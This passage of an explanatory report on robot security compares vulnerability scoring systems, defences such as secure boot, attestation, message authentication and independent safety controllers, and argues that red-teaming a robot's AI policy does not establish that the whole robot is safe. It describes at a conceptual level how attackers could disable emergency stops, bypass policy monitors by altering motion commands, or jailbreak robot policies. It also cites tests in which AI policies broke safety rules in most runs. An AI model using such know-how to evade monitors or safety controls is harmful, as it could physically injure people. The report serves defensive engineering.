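IOActive overstates the physical danger in one place. It writes that anyone up to 70 metres away could send motor commands to the exoskeleton, but in the paper that distance comes from the data sheet for the window cleaner's Bluetooth module. An attacker could plausibly turn off the window cleaner's suction while it hangs from the glass, though the researchers don't report doing this to a robot on a window.

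### What the standard severity score measures

A CVSS score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage it does to a computer system. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3 calculates

exploitability = 8.22 × V × D × P × U,

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

V is higher when the attacker can strike from farther away, D when the attack is less complex, P when it needs fewer privileges, and U when it needs no action by a user. C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low loss and 0.56 for high loss. The final score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

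The formula has no term for injury, so losing control of a database and losing control of a robot arm can both count as a high loss of integrity. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) cites a flaw in a plug-in car device that could let an attacker cause a crash. The flaw scored 7.6, or 8.8 if the assessor counted effects beyond the device.

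Version 4 of CVSS covers human safety more fully. It has a safety label, which CERT/CC's *Safety* defines using the injury categories of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. But the label does not affect the final score, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* from FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS. Assessors can include human safety among a flaw's effects on other systems, and Rapid7 (2023) notes that users can also enter it when they adapt a score to their own setting. A hospital could therefore raise the score for a robot that works beside patients, but a reader who sees only the published number may not know whether anyone considered injury.

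### Adding physical harm to the score

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to include physical harm directly. They add a safety value H to the impact formula:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) + 1.2H].

H is 0 if the flaw has no known safety effect, 0.15 if it could damage the surroundings and 0.35 if it could hurt people. A danger to people therefore adds about 2.7 points. RVSS also raises the score for physical attacks on robots in public places and for flaws known for a long time.

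A flaw in transport robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) has a score on both scoring systems. Robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords on their safety controller, the small computer that handles protective stops. An attacker on the robot's internal network could use these passwords to disable the emergency stop, according to MiR's *PSA-007*. The table below uses ratings published by Alias Robotics.

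| Part of the score | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | 3.9: from any network, simple, no login | 0.8: from the internal network, complex, some privileges needed |
| Damage to the computer system | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Danger to people | Not counted | 2.7 |
| Total | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The RVSS score is lower than the CVSS score, even though it includes possible injury, because the assessors made different assumptions about access. Without the safety term, the RVSS total would be 6.7. With the easier access assumed under CVSS, it would be 12.5, capped at 10. The access assumption affects the result about as much as the danger to people does. MiR's advisory supports the assumption of internal access, but adds that another flaw could let an attacker into the internal network.

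RVSS has trouble separating dangerous robots from fairly harmless ones. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues say that a slow telepresence robot, a screen on wheels, poses little risk to people or its surroundings. Yet they score one of its flaws 10 out of 10, the same as a flaw that could disable an industrial arm's safety mechanisms. Their age rule can also raise a score when the possible injury stays the same. The main advantage of RVSS is that assessors must state whether people could get hurt, and this answer may be more useful than the total score.

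The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, which neither of the other scores does. For the MiR flaw, Vulners' *CVE-2020-10276 RVD#2558* (2020) lists an EPSS value of 0.2% beside the CVSS score of 9.8. EPSS is trained on recorded attacks, most of which probably involve ordinary computers, so its estimate for a warehouse robot is uncertain.

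## Defences and how far they limit physical harm

A defence works only while the parts it relies on are outside the attacker's control. Encrypting a robot's link, for example, does not protect against an attacker who has root access to the computer at either end. The table lists defences roughly in order of how many parts they rely on, from most to fewest.

| Defence | What must still be trustworthy | An attack it stops | An attack it doesn't stop |
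|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | The monitoring computer, its data and whoever responds | A program that floods the robot with forged speeds, if the response is quick | One forged command that does its harm at once |
| Network separation | The firewall and every device on the robot's side of it | ROS 2 messages from an infected office laptop | A takeover over Bluetooth |
| Authenticated messages | The computers and keys at both ends | Forged or repeated commands | Malware on the operator's computer |
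| Per-device keys | The key storage and the server's access rules | Use of one robot's key to control another | Commands to a whole fleet, if the server's rules allow them |
| Signed updates with rollback protection | The manufacturer's private key and build computers | Altered firmware, or an old version with a known flaw | Malicious code added before the manufacturer signs |
| Remote attestation | The security chip and the server that checks its reports | Secret replacement of the approved software | An attack on approved software after it starts |
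| Secure boot | The start-up code and public key in the chip | Altered software written to storage through a USB port | An attack on genuine software while it runs |
| Independent safety controller | Its own processor, sensors and brakes | Excessive speed or force, whatever the main computer commands | Harm within the limits, such as slow movement with a knife |

### Checking the robot's software

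Secure boot starts with a small program that the chip maker fixes permanently in the hardware. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. On Unitree's Go2, these checks would have rejected software altered through the USB port.

The secure boot chain checks software only when the robot starts. In the UniBLEed attack, Laflamme exploited a genuine program that was already running, which secure boot would have accepted. A restart would remove an attacker's code if it existed only in memory, but it wouldn't undo changes to files that the chain doesn't cover. On many robots, these include the file that contains the joint limits.

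To reject genuine but outdated firmware, the robot also needs a version counter that can only go up. Installing version 8 raises the counter to 8, and the robot will no longer install version 7. But this also means the owner can't go back to version 7 if version 8 makes the robot move badly.

Remote attestation lets a distant server check which software a robot started. At each stage of start-up, the robot hashes the next piece of software to get a value m, and a security chip combines it with a stored value r:

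r ← H(r ‖ m).

H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. A change to any program changes the final r, and later programs can't set it back. The server sends the robot a random number, the chip signs that number together with r, and the server compares r with the value for the approved software. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report.

A skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip by attaching a device to its connections, according to the CHIPS Alliance, which publishes an open security-chip design called Caliptra. Building the security functions into the main chip makes this much harder. Even a correct report has a limited effect on physical harm, because an attacker who controls the robot can keep moving it even if the server warns the owner or stops sending the robot tasks.

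### The Caliptra flaw

Secure boot and attestation also depend on the checking software being correct. Caliptra is a small security block that chip makers build into their chips to verify firmware and report what is running. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes ways to use language models to find errors that don't crash a program. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the researchers found new bugs in several projects, including Caliptra.

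Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-11835 and says the developers have fixed it. NIST's official record, *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), dates from August 3, so the flaw was public four months before Anthropic's post.

During an update, Caliptra accepted a memory address for the new firmware without confirming that it was in the approved area. An attacker could let Caliptra verify genuine firmware, then change it before Caliptra loaded it. Attestation would still report the hash of the genuine version because it uses the result of the same check. The flaw therefore defeats both firmware verification and attestation.

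The flaw affects versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's start-up code. An attacker exploiting it doesn't forge a signature but must already control the firmware of another controller on the chip, which helps explain the moderate severity score of 5.6 out of 10. Chip makers normally build start-up code permanently into the chip, so a corrected design may not help chips they have already made.

SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-5818* describes a different Caliptra flaw, in which the software misread a function's result. An attacker could use this to bypass the check on a microcontroller's firmware during an update done without a restart.

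Neither flaw shows that anyone can forge a robot's firmware signature or break into its links. The CHIPS Alliance designed Caliptra for data-centre hardware such as server processors, network cards and storage drives. The flaws could affect robots indirectly if a manufacturer's cloud service runs on such hardware. They are more useful as examples of how a signature check can fail even when the signature method is sound.

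AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found an 18-year-old flaw that can bypass Secure Boot, the version of this defence used on PCs and servers, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). The flaw is in EDK II, open-source code that underpins most server firmware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. A robot whose main computer uses EDK II might have the same flaw, but Anthropic's account concerns servers.

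### Protecting messages and networks

To authenticate a message m, the sender adds a counter c and a tag t, which it computes with a secret key k:

t = MAC(k, c ‖ m).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes from the message and its counter using a shared secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ or the counter hasn't increased. Both checks are necessary. The Raven II surgical robot ignored old commands but had no tag, so an attacker could take it over with a single forged message carrying a newer number. SROS2 can provide both checks for ROS 2 messages.

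Programming errors can leave part of a message unprotected. NIST's *CVE-2026-6458 Detail* describes another Caliptra flaw, in which the tag sometimes did not cover the first batch of encrypted data. If a robot's software had the same error, an attacker might be able to change the beginning of a command without invalidating its tag.

Per-device keys limit the damage from a stolen key. UniPwn worked on several models because they all had the same key, whereas Boston Dynamics gives each Spot its own, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*. The Shark vacuums had individual certificates too, but the server let anyone with one vacuum's certificate command the others.

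Network separation puts the robot behind a firewall or on its own Wi-Fi network, as Modern Robotics & A.I. advises households to do with smart devices. The firewall usually must still allow the robot's connection to its manufacturer, so false commands from a compromised cloud service can get through.

Intrusion detection compares messages or movements with known attacks or with normal behaviour. It can easily detect, for example, sixty speed commands a second on a topic that normally carries ten. But it prevents harm only if the response comes in time. According to the quadruped survey, four-legged robots can lose their balance within 50 milliseconds of receiving false sensor data, while wheeled robots can tolerate such data for more than 500. A monitor that needs 227 milliseconds of data, like the one tested on Raven II recordings, might be fast enough for a wheeled robot but would be too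 slow for a legged one.

### What the encryption warning means for robots

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, but did not specify the discoveries (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). In a joint statement with two other US agencies, the NSA also said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). These statements can both be true if the danger lies mainly in the future. Axios reported that AI companies told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power, according to Constantin's *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026).

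The NSA's guidance, which is mainly for classified and military networks, tells operators to remove several cryptographic methods, including some widely used to sign software and secure websites. It doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods.

If someone later breaks the method a manufacturer uses to sign its firmware, an attacker could sign altered firmware without stealing the private key, and secure boot would accept it. Robots with a long working life are the most exposed, especially if their start-up code can check only one kind of signature. The NSA warns that buyers who don't get quantum-resistant protection from the start may later have to replace hardware.

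Robot links that use the same cryptographic methods as websites have a similar problem. An attacker can record encrypted video from a home now and decrypt it years later, once the method is broken, and the NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. A forged command, however, is useful only while a robot still accepts the broken method.

Choosing a replacement is not entirely simple, because some of the new standards rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography a few days before the warning. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged. A manufacturer would be wise to design its robots so that it can change the signature method as well as the key.

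The warning makes little difference for many current robots. The HOBOT window cleaner accepts unsigned firmware, and the Vision 60's control link has no authentication, so an attacker doesn't need to break any cryptography.

### A safety controller that doesn't rely on the main computer

The defences above are meant to keep attackers out or detect them. An independent safety controller limits what attackers can do after they get in. It is a small, separate computer that measures the robot's speed, force or position and cuts the drive power or applies the brakes when a value passes a fixed limit. It does this regardless of who sent the command or whether the policy is working. Feng and colleagues call the physical layer the last line of defence and recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands.

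Suppose an attacker has full control of the main computer in a 50-kilogram wheeled robot with a top speed of 3 metres per second. The safety controller has a limit v of 1 metre per second and takes t = 0.1 seconds to react. The attacker accelerates the robot at a = 2 metres per second squared, and the brakes slow it at b = 2 metres per second squared. After the robot reaches the limit, it travels

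d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

before it stops. The first two terms are the distance covered before the brakes act, and the last is the braking distance. The table compares this with a robot that has no speed limit and is already at top speed when a separate person-detecting scanner triggers the brakes.

| | Limit of 1 m/s | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the brakes act | 1.2 m/s | 3 m/s |
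| Distance before the brakes act | 0.11 m | 0.30 m |
| Braking distance | 0.36 m | 2.25 m |
| Total stopping distance | 0.47 m | 2.55 m |
| Highest kinetic energy | 36 joules | 225 joules |

The limit reduces the stopping distance by about four-fifths and the energy by about five-sixths, even though the attacker controls every command. Both also depend on how quickly the safety controller reacts. If it took 0.2 seconds, the robot would reach 1.4 metres per second and need 0.73 metres to stop. Feng and colleagues suggest using the response time of hardware interlocks as one measure of how controllable a robot is.

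With only a speed limit, the attacker could still drive the robot into a person at 0.9 metres per second without triggering it. To prevent this, the safety controller also needs the scanner, with a range longer than the stopping distance. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.12 metres in the 0.7 seconds it takes to stop, so the scanner has to detect them at least 1.59 metres away. Without the speed limit, the scanner would need a range of 5.11 metres.

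A force limit has a similar weakness. A push of 100 newtons through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres produces 0.1 newtons of force per square millimetre. The same push through a blade that touches 1 square millimetre produces 1,000 times as much pressure. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, covers pressure and energy as well as force for this reason, but a controller that measures only force can't detect which object the robot is holding.

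Legged robots are harder to protect because cutting their power can make them fall. To lower the body safely, the safety controller would have to keep the robot balanced, which takes far more complex software than checking a speed. More complex software is more likely to have flaws.

### When the safety controller isn't independent

These limits hold only if an attacker on the main computer can't change the safety controller, its measurements or its control of the brakes. An attacker with root access can switch off a speed check that runs as another program on the main computer. Laflamme warned that his attack on Unitree's G1 could disable the robot's collision detection in this way.

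A separate safety controller doesn't help if an attacker can reach it over a shared network. MiR transport robots had one, but its default passwords let someone on the robot's internal network disable the emergency stop. A safer connection would let the safety controller send its status to the main computer but not accept commands from it.

A shared update route creates the same problem more slowly. A safety controller that loaded its firmware from the main computer, as the axis computer in ABB's factory arm did, would also load any version an attacker had planted there. ABB's safety board avoided this because users could not reprogram it. If a safety controller needs updates, it should check their signatures itself, preferably with a separate key, and accept them only after someone turns a physical switch. Updates then take longer, since a technician may have to visit every robot.

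The safety controller also needs its own sensors. Otherwise, motor firmware that under-reports the speed, as in the earlier example, would hide the excess speed from the safety controller too. A stop should stay in force until someone at the robot releases it, unlike the shutdown that Makris overrode on a Yarbo mower.

Duplicate controllers don't automatically solve these problems. Feng and colleagues say the older functional-safety standards address random hardware failures and systematic software faults. If two controllers each fail independently in 1 of 1,000 emergencies, both fail in only 1 of a million. But if they run the same firmware, an attacker may be able to defeat both with the same change.

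### Where to place a monitor

Many proposed safeguards for learned policies watch the policy itself. RedVLA's guard, for example, reads its internal activity. Gong and colleagues describe the steps after the policy in a way that shows what such a monitor misses. The policy chooses an action aₜ, a control module turns it into a motion command cₜ, and the execution module moves the robot from state xₜ to the next:

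cₜ = K(aₜ, xₜ), then xₜ₊₁ = E(xₜ, cₜ).

A monitor on the policy calculates a risk score from two inputs, the policy's internal activity zₜ and its action aₜ. If an attacker replaces the command cₜ with another, both inputs stay the same. The score therefore doesn't change, and more training can't help the monitor detect the attack.

The next camera images may show the wrong movement, but in the UR10e set-up images are 1.25 seconds apart, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel 1.25 metres in that time.

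| Place of the check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's internal activity | Signs that the policy is about to act dangerously | Any change to the action afterwards |
| Policy's output | A dangerous planned action | Any change to the action afterwards |
| Motion controller's output | A command that is too fast or physically implausible | Changes between the controller and the motor, as on the Raven II |
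| Joint or wheel, with a separate sensor | Excessive real movement, whatever caused it | A harmful movement within the limits |

A check beside the motors has less information about the situation. Pouring hot water into a cup may involve the same joint speeds as pouring it over someone's hand. A monitor with access to the camera images and the policy's plan is more likely to detect the hand. Feng and colleagues recommend checking actions against physical limits while keeping checks on their meaning and context.

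The computer running the policy could also sign each action, and a controller near the motors could check the signature and compare the measured movement with the signed action. This would reveal tampering between that computer and the motors, but not an attack on the computer itself, which would then sign the wrong action.

### Mature defences and unprotected robots

The quadruped survey rates defences by Technology Readiness Level, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in real use). Communication protections score 7 to 9, but defences for perception and for the operator's side, including virtual-reality headsets, score 3 to 5, which means they are largely experimental.

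The high ratings are for defences that manufacturers can already build but do not always include in the robots they sell. Boston Dynamics encrypts and authenticates the control link on Spot, while Ghost Robotics sold the Vision 60 without either protection. Spanish researchers also found that the Vision 60's administration page required no login, and INCIBE's 2026 advisory lists no fix. UniPwn worked because Unitree's robots had effectively no authentication over Bluetooth.

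Modern Robotics & A.I. concludes from recent attacks and the December 2026 database that robots are usually weakest in their wireless setup and cloud accounts. Many known flaws are therefore where the survey rates defences as most mature, and manufacturers could fix many of them with methods that already work.

According to the survey, authentication in one layer also doesn't automatically protect the next, so its ratings of individual defences are a poor guide to the security of a whole robot. Its comparison of six commercial platforms relies on public documents, which may leave out protections that manufacturers keep private. Buyers need to know which connections on a particular robot require authentication. They have fewer options against false sensor data, because most of the defences are not yet ready to buy.

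## Whether evidence about the policy supports a claim about the robot

A hospital considering a delivery robot might have a good red-teaming report on the robot's policy, a certificate for its brakes and no information about its Bluetooth setup. To decide whether the robot is safe enough for its wards, the hospital needs to know what these documents prove together. Engineers answer such questions with a safety case, a type of assurance case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) reports that military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power all require safety cases.

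### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in an assurance case is a statement about the system, such as "this robot will stop before it hits anyone on the ward". The evidence might be 200 braking tests in which the robot always stopped within half a metre. The argument explains why the tests support the claim, and here it depends on the ward's floor having as much grip as the test floor. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a link between evidence and claim a warrant. He called the reasons for trusting a warrant its backing, which here could be grip measurements from both floors.

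The argument would fail if the floor were wet, even though every test result would still be true. Safety engineers call a fact like this a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Assurance 2.0, a recent method in which engineers search for defeaters, aiming for a case that new information is unlikely to overturn.

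### The premise that policy tests leave out

The argument from a policy test to a safe robot has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The policy rarely acts unsafely under red-teaming.
2. The robot does what the policy outputs.
3. Therefore, the robot is rarely unsafe.

Red-teaming provides evidence about the policy but not about whether the robot does what the policy outputs. Tests like RedVLA, by Zhang and colleagues, assume that the robot carries out the policy's outputs, so no result could show that it doesn't. They also assume that the sensor data is correct and the model is unaltered.

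The premise about the policy isn't yet true of the six models in RedVLA, which broke safety rules in most runs. Even a low rate of violations in these tests would not be the rate of harm in ordinary use, because the testers chose the scenes to cause trouble. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would also require an estimate of how often such scenes occur.

Barrett and colleagues borrow the term "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for a simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough for the decision at hand. The assumption that the robot does what the policy outputs is usually true enough for comparing two policies on the same arm, but it may not be for deciding whether to use the arm in a building where a stranger could connect to it.

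Bad test results therefore support conclusions about the robot more directly than good ones. If a real arm in working order picks up a knife when it should not, securing its network link won't solve the problem. If the arm behaves well, the result supports only the claim that the robot is safe in such scenes while the stack is intact. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots that use AI, argues more generally that evidence about one part doesn't automatically transfer to another part or to the whole robot. Under this framework, offline tests of a model don't directly cover physical interaction or real use.

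### Security-informed safety

Bloomfield and colleagues examined how security changes an existing safety case, using a device such as a medical infusion pump as their example. The hazards stay the same, but engineers have to reconsider how likely they are, because the original case assumed that nobody was trying to cause an accident. The table applies four claims from their example to a robot.

| Claim about the device | Meaning for a robot | Something that would defeat it |
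|---|---|---|
| The evaluated device is safe | The robot and policy behave safely in the laboratory | The arm grasps a knife during a test |
| The supplied device is equivalent to it | The customer's robot runs the same software | A supplier's package contains malicious code |
| The device is configured safely | Its settings and passwords are secure on site | The safety controller still has its default password |
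| The device will stay safe | It can withstand later faults and attacks | Someone publishes a key that every robot shares |

Policy red-teaming supports only the claim about the evaluated device, and only in part. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the equivalence claim particularly important for security. They note that it can be hard to prove even without an attacker, because digital systems often undergo small changes. Protection also weakens as attackers improve, which may shorten the time a device is safe to use.

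They also add the claim, missing from the original case, that the device must not help anyone attack it or other systems. A robot that contains a key to the whole fleet would not meet this requirement even if it never hurt anyone itself. Attackers can also target the evidence, for example with a testing tool built to leave out what it finds.

The UK's National Protective Security Authority recommends this approach. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it doesn't consider security, and repeats the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe". The slogan is slightly too strong, because a toy robot with an open radio link may be too light and slow to injure anyone. But its manufacturer would have to show this, and testing its policy would not be enough.

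### How much a better policy reduces the risk

The chance that a robot harms someone is the sum of two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | intact) × P(intact) + P(harm | compromised) × P(compromised).

The vertical bar means "given that", and "compromised" means that an attacker controls part of the stack. Suppose that, over a year, a robot with an intact stack has a 0.0001 chance of harming someone. The chance of a compromise is 0.001, and the chance of harm after a compromise is 0.1. These numbers are invented and don't describe any real robot. They give

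0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0002.

If developers make the policy a hundred times safer, the total falls only to about 0.0001, because the risk from compromise stays the same. The table shows how many robots per million are expected to harm someone each year.

| Improvement | With the stack intact | After a compromise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Policy 100 times safer | 1 | 100 | 101 |
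| Compromise 10 times rarer | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With these numbers, a perfect policy could only halve the risk. The policy and compromise contribute equally to the risk when about 1 robot in 1,000 is compromised each year. If compromise is rarer than that, the policy is the larger problem. Once the policy is a hundred times safer, the two contribute equally at about 1 in 100,000, so a safer policy requires stronger evidence about the rest of the stack.

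*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to the chance that a risk estimate rests on a flawed argument. In its example, a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

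They consider the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower, and reply that when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher. They also accept that such a correction matters mainly when the stakes are high, and that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire would not justify the analysis. The same may be true of a single robot vacuum, but a flaw in a large fleet raises the stakes.

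### One flaw in a whole fleet

Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 robots with the risk of compromise given above. On average, one robot a year will harm someone after a compromise. If attackers break into robots independently and one at a time, about 98% of years will have three or fewer such incidents.

Now suppose that all the robots share one flaw, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses it against the whole fleet. If that happens, about 1,000 robots harm someone, perhaps within the same hour. The average is still one a year, but hospitals and emergency services could not prepare for such an attack by planning for the average.

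A good safety record would also be much weaker evidence of low risk with the shared flaw than with independent break-ins. If break-ins are independent, the chance of ten years without an incident is about 1 in 22,000, so such a record would be strong evidence that the risk is lower than assumed. With the shared flaw, that chance is 99%, whether or not anyone has fixed it.

The Shark vacuums were closer to the second case, since one certificate was enough to send commands to many of them. A policy can be a shared weakness too, because a faulty update may reach every robot. But each robot would still have to meet a situation the policy handles badly before it failed, while an attacker with access to the fleet can choose when to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore warns against pooling evidence in an assurance case without considering failures with a common cause.

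### "Other teams test the rest of the stack"

It is sensible for separate teams to test the policy and the network, but each team's results depend on assumptions about the other's part. Suppose the policy team assumes that camera images are never more than a tenth of a second old, and the network team checks that nobody can forge or alter them. The robot can pass both teams' tests and still hit someone if an attacker delays genuine images by two seconds, because neither team tested for delay.

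*Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, lists common mistakes of this kind. One is to assume that safety approval also covers security. Another is for safety and security engineers to treat each other's measures as perfect. BSI advises both groups to record their assumptions and test each other's.

In an example from the University of York, false data sent to the planner that sets an autonomous vehicle's target speed could make the vehicle crash into obstacles that its LiDAR had correctly detected. The boundary between two teams' work can also fail. Menon and Vidalis point out that a security breach may remove the separation between safety-critical software and other software.

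The results are also hard to combine. Barrett and colleagues studied a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They concluded that such companies would benefit from a safety case for the AI component, but that developers of frontier AI don't currently provide one. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a UK association of safety engineers, notes that there is little guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security argument, and offers a framework for one. A manufacturer can rely on another team's work only if it can name the team and show what it tested.

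### "Talking a robot into harm is easier than hacking it"

Liu and colleagues observe that an attacker may not need to take over a motor controller if false information can make the model choose a harmful action. Researchers have jailbroken commercial robots using only carefully worded requests. If manipulating the model is the easiest attack, it seems reasonable to test the policy first.

That is a good reason to test the policy, but an attacker can switch to another route once the policy is secure. Suppose it takes one day to find a wording that works and three days to break into the robot's wireless link. If developers make the wording a hundred times harder to find, the attacker can break into the link instead, so the attack takes three days rather than one. Further improvements to the policy won't make it take longer until someone also secures the link.

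Talking a robot into a harmful task is also not always easier than taking over its controls. Some of the robots described earlier had default passwords or shared keys, and an attacker who controls the motors doesn't need the policy to be good at the task. The number of papers on each kind of attack doesn't show which is easier because, as Liu and colleagues say, it measures researchers' attention, not the probability of an attack.

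Some attacks depend on flaws in both the policy and the rest of the robot. Nagaraja and colleagues describe one that slips hidden instructions into a user's request on the network. It needs both an insecure communication link and a model that follows the added text, so testing only the link or only the model would miss one of the conditions.

### "Safety functions limit the harm either way"

Suppose an independent speed or force limit makes harm ten times less likely, whether the dangerous command comes from a bad policy or an attacker. The total in the earlier example then falls from 200 to 20 per million robots, a much larger reduction than the hundredfold better policy achieved.

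This is a strong argument for safety functions, but it doesn't make policy tests any better as evidence about the robot. The manufacturer needs separate evidence that the safety function works and that an attacker can't reach it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security problems are likely to undermine the independence of safety barriers. If an attacker who compromises the robot can also disable the limit in half of cases, the chance of harm after a compromise is

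0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055,

and the total rises from 20 to 65 per million.

The objection also applies to policy testing. A safety function good enough to make attacks on the stack harmless would also prevent the same injuries when the policy made a mistake, so there would be less need to red-team the policy for them. In practice, a robot can still do harm within its limits, so testing both the stack and the policy remains useful.

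### "Nobody knows the probability of an attack"

Unlike a worn-out bearing, an attacker can respond to the defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which a defender expects plan A to succeed 30% of the time and plan B 60% of the time, so the defender assumes the attacker will choose B and puts every resource into defending against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will switch to A. Splitting the defences would save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 if they all went to B.

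Robots make such research easy, because an attacker can buy the same model and practise on it at home. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) also criticises formulas that multiply the chance of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences, because they ignore correlations between these factors. For instance, someone who wants to cause injury will wait until a person is near the robot, which raises the chance of harm after a compromise well above the average.

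Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating attacks and natural hazards, since both estimates depend on what we currently know. A defender can always put a number on a belief, but publishing the number or acting on it can change what the attacker does. Comparisons are more reliable than exact figures. In *Notions of Risk*, the safety expert Martyn Thomas (2016) argues that relative likelihoods make sense even though exploitation isn't random. His example is that a burglary is more likely after a mass escape from a nearby prison. Similarly, attacks on a robot become more likely after someone publishes its keys.

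Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of probabilities and choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. The table applies this method to the invented figures, again per million robots per year.

| Robots compromised each year | No improvement | Policy 100 times safer | Harm after a compromise 10 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 101 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 101 | 110 |
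| 1 in 10 | 10,090 | 10,001 | 1,090 |

A hundredfold better policy reduces the risk about fiftyfold in the top row and by less than 1% in the bottom row. If all three rows are plausible, reducing the harm after a compromise is the safer choice, because its worst-case risk is about nine times lower. If a robot is so well isolated that the bottom row is unrealistic, the better policy has a slight advantage.

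The uncertainty is therefore a reason not to quote a single figure for the whole robot, but it doesn't justify leaving out the risk of compromise. Anyone who calls a robot safe based on policy tests alone is assuming that the probability of attack is close to zero.

### "A secure stack doesn't make a bad policy safe"

If the policy outputs a command to grasp a knife by the blade, an encrypted link will still deliver it. Suppose the chance of harm with an intact stack is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. There would then be about 10,090 cases of harm per million robots, and preventing every compromise would only reduce that to 10,000. More than 1 robot in 11 would have to be compromised each year before compromised stacks caused more harm than the policy.

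For a robot that runs a weak policy near people, improving the policy may well be the best first step. RedVLA's results suggest that many current models are weak, at least in difficult scenes. But the objection supports testing both the policy and the control stack, since a good result for one provides little evidence about the other.

### What a policy evaluation can claim

A policy evaluation can show how often a particular model, on a particular robot or simulator, broke certain safety rules in the scenes tested while the rest of the stack worked normally. It can also compare models under the same conditions and identify unsafe behaviour to fix before the robot is used, but it can't give the probability that the robot will hurt someone.

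Safety cases already allow for claims with conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes claims that hold only under stated constraints, and classes red-teaming as empirical evidence. Some security researchers already state their constraints. Nagaraja and colleagues, for example, write that they exclude poisoned training data and groups of robots, and that they never assume the language model's output is safe. A policy evaluation could include a similar statement:

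> These results apply to [model version] on [robot, controller and firmware versions], for [tasks and scenes]. The evaluators assumed that sensor data reached the policy unaltered and on time, that the robot ran the model they tested, and that its motors carried out the model's actions as sent. They did not test attacks on firmware, internal messages, wireless links, cloud services or remote operators. A safety claim about the robot needs separate evidence for each assumption. [Name or role] is responsible for that evidence and will review it after any software change or relevant security disclosure.

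Bloomfield and colleagues would add a description of the expected attackers and their resources, because a robot in a locked laboratory needs different evidence from one in a public lobby. The review condition matters because, as BSI warns, protection that is good enough today may not be tomorrow. When researchers published UniPwn, the measured performance of any policy on a Unitree G1 stayed the same, but it became much harder to defend the assumption that the motors would carry out that policy's actions.

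Evaluators may copy such a statement into every report without thinking about it. Naming the software versions and the person responsible makes this less likely, since a hospital can then ask that person for the evidence.

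## Whole-system tests, standards and laws

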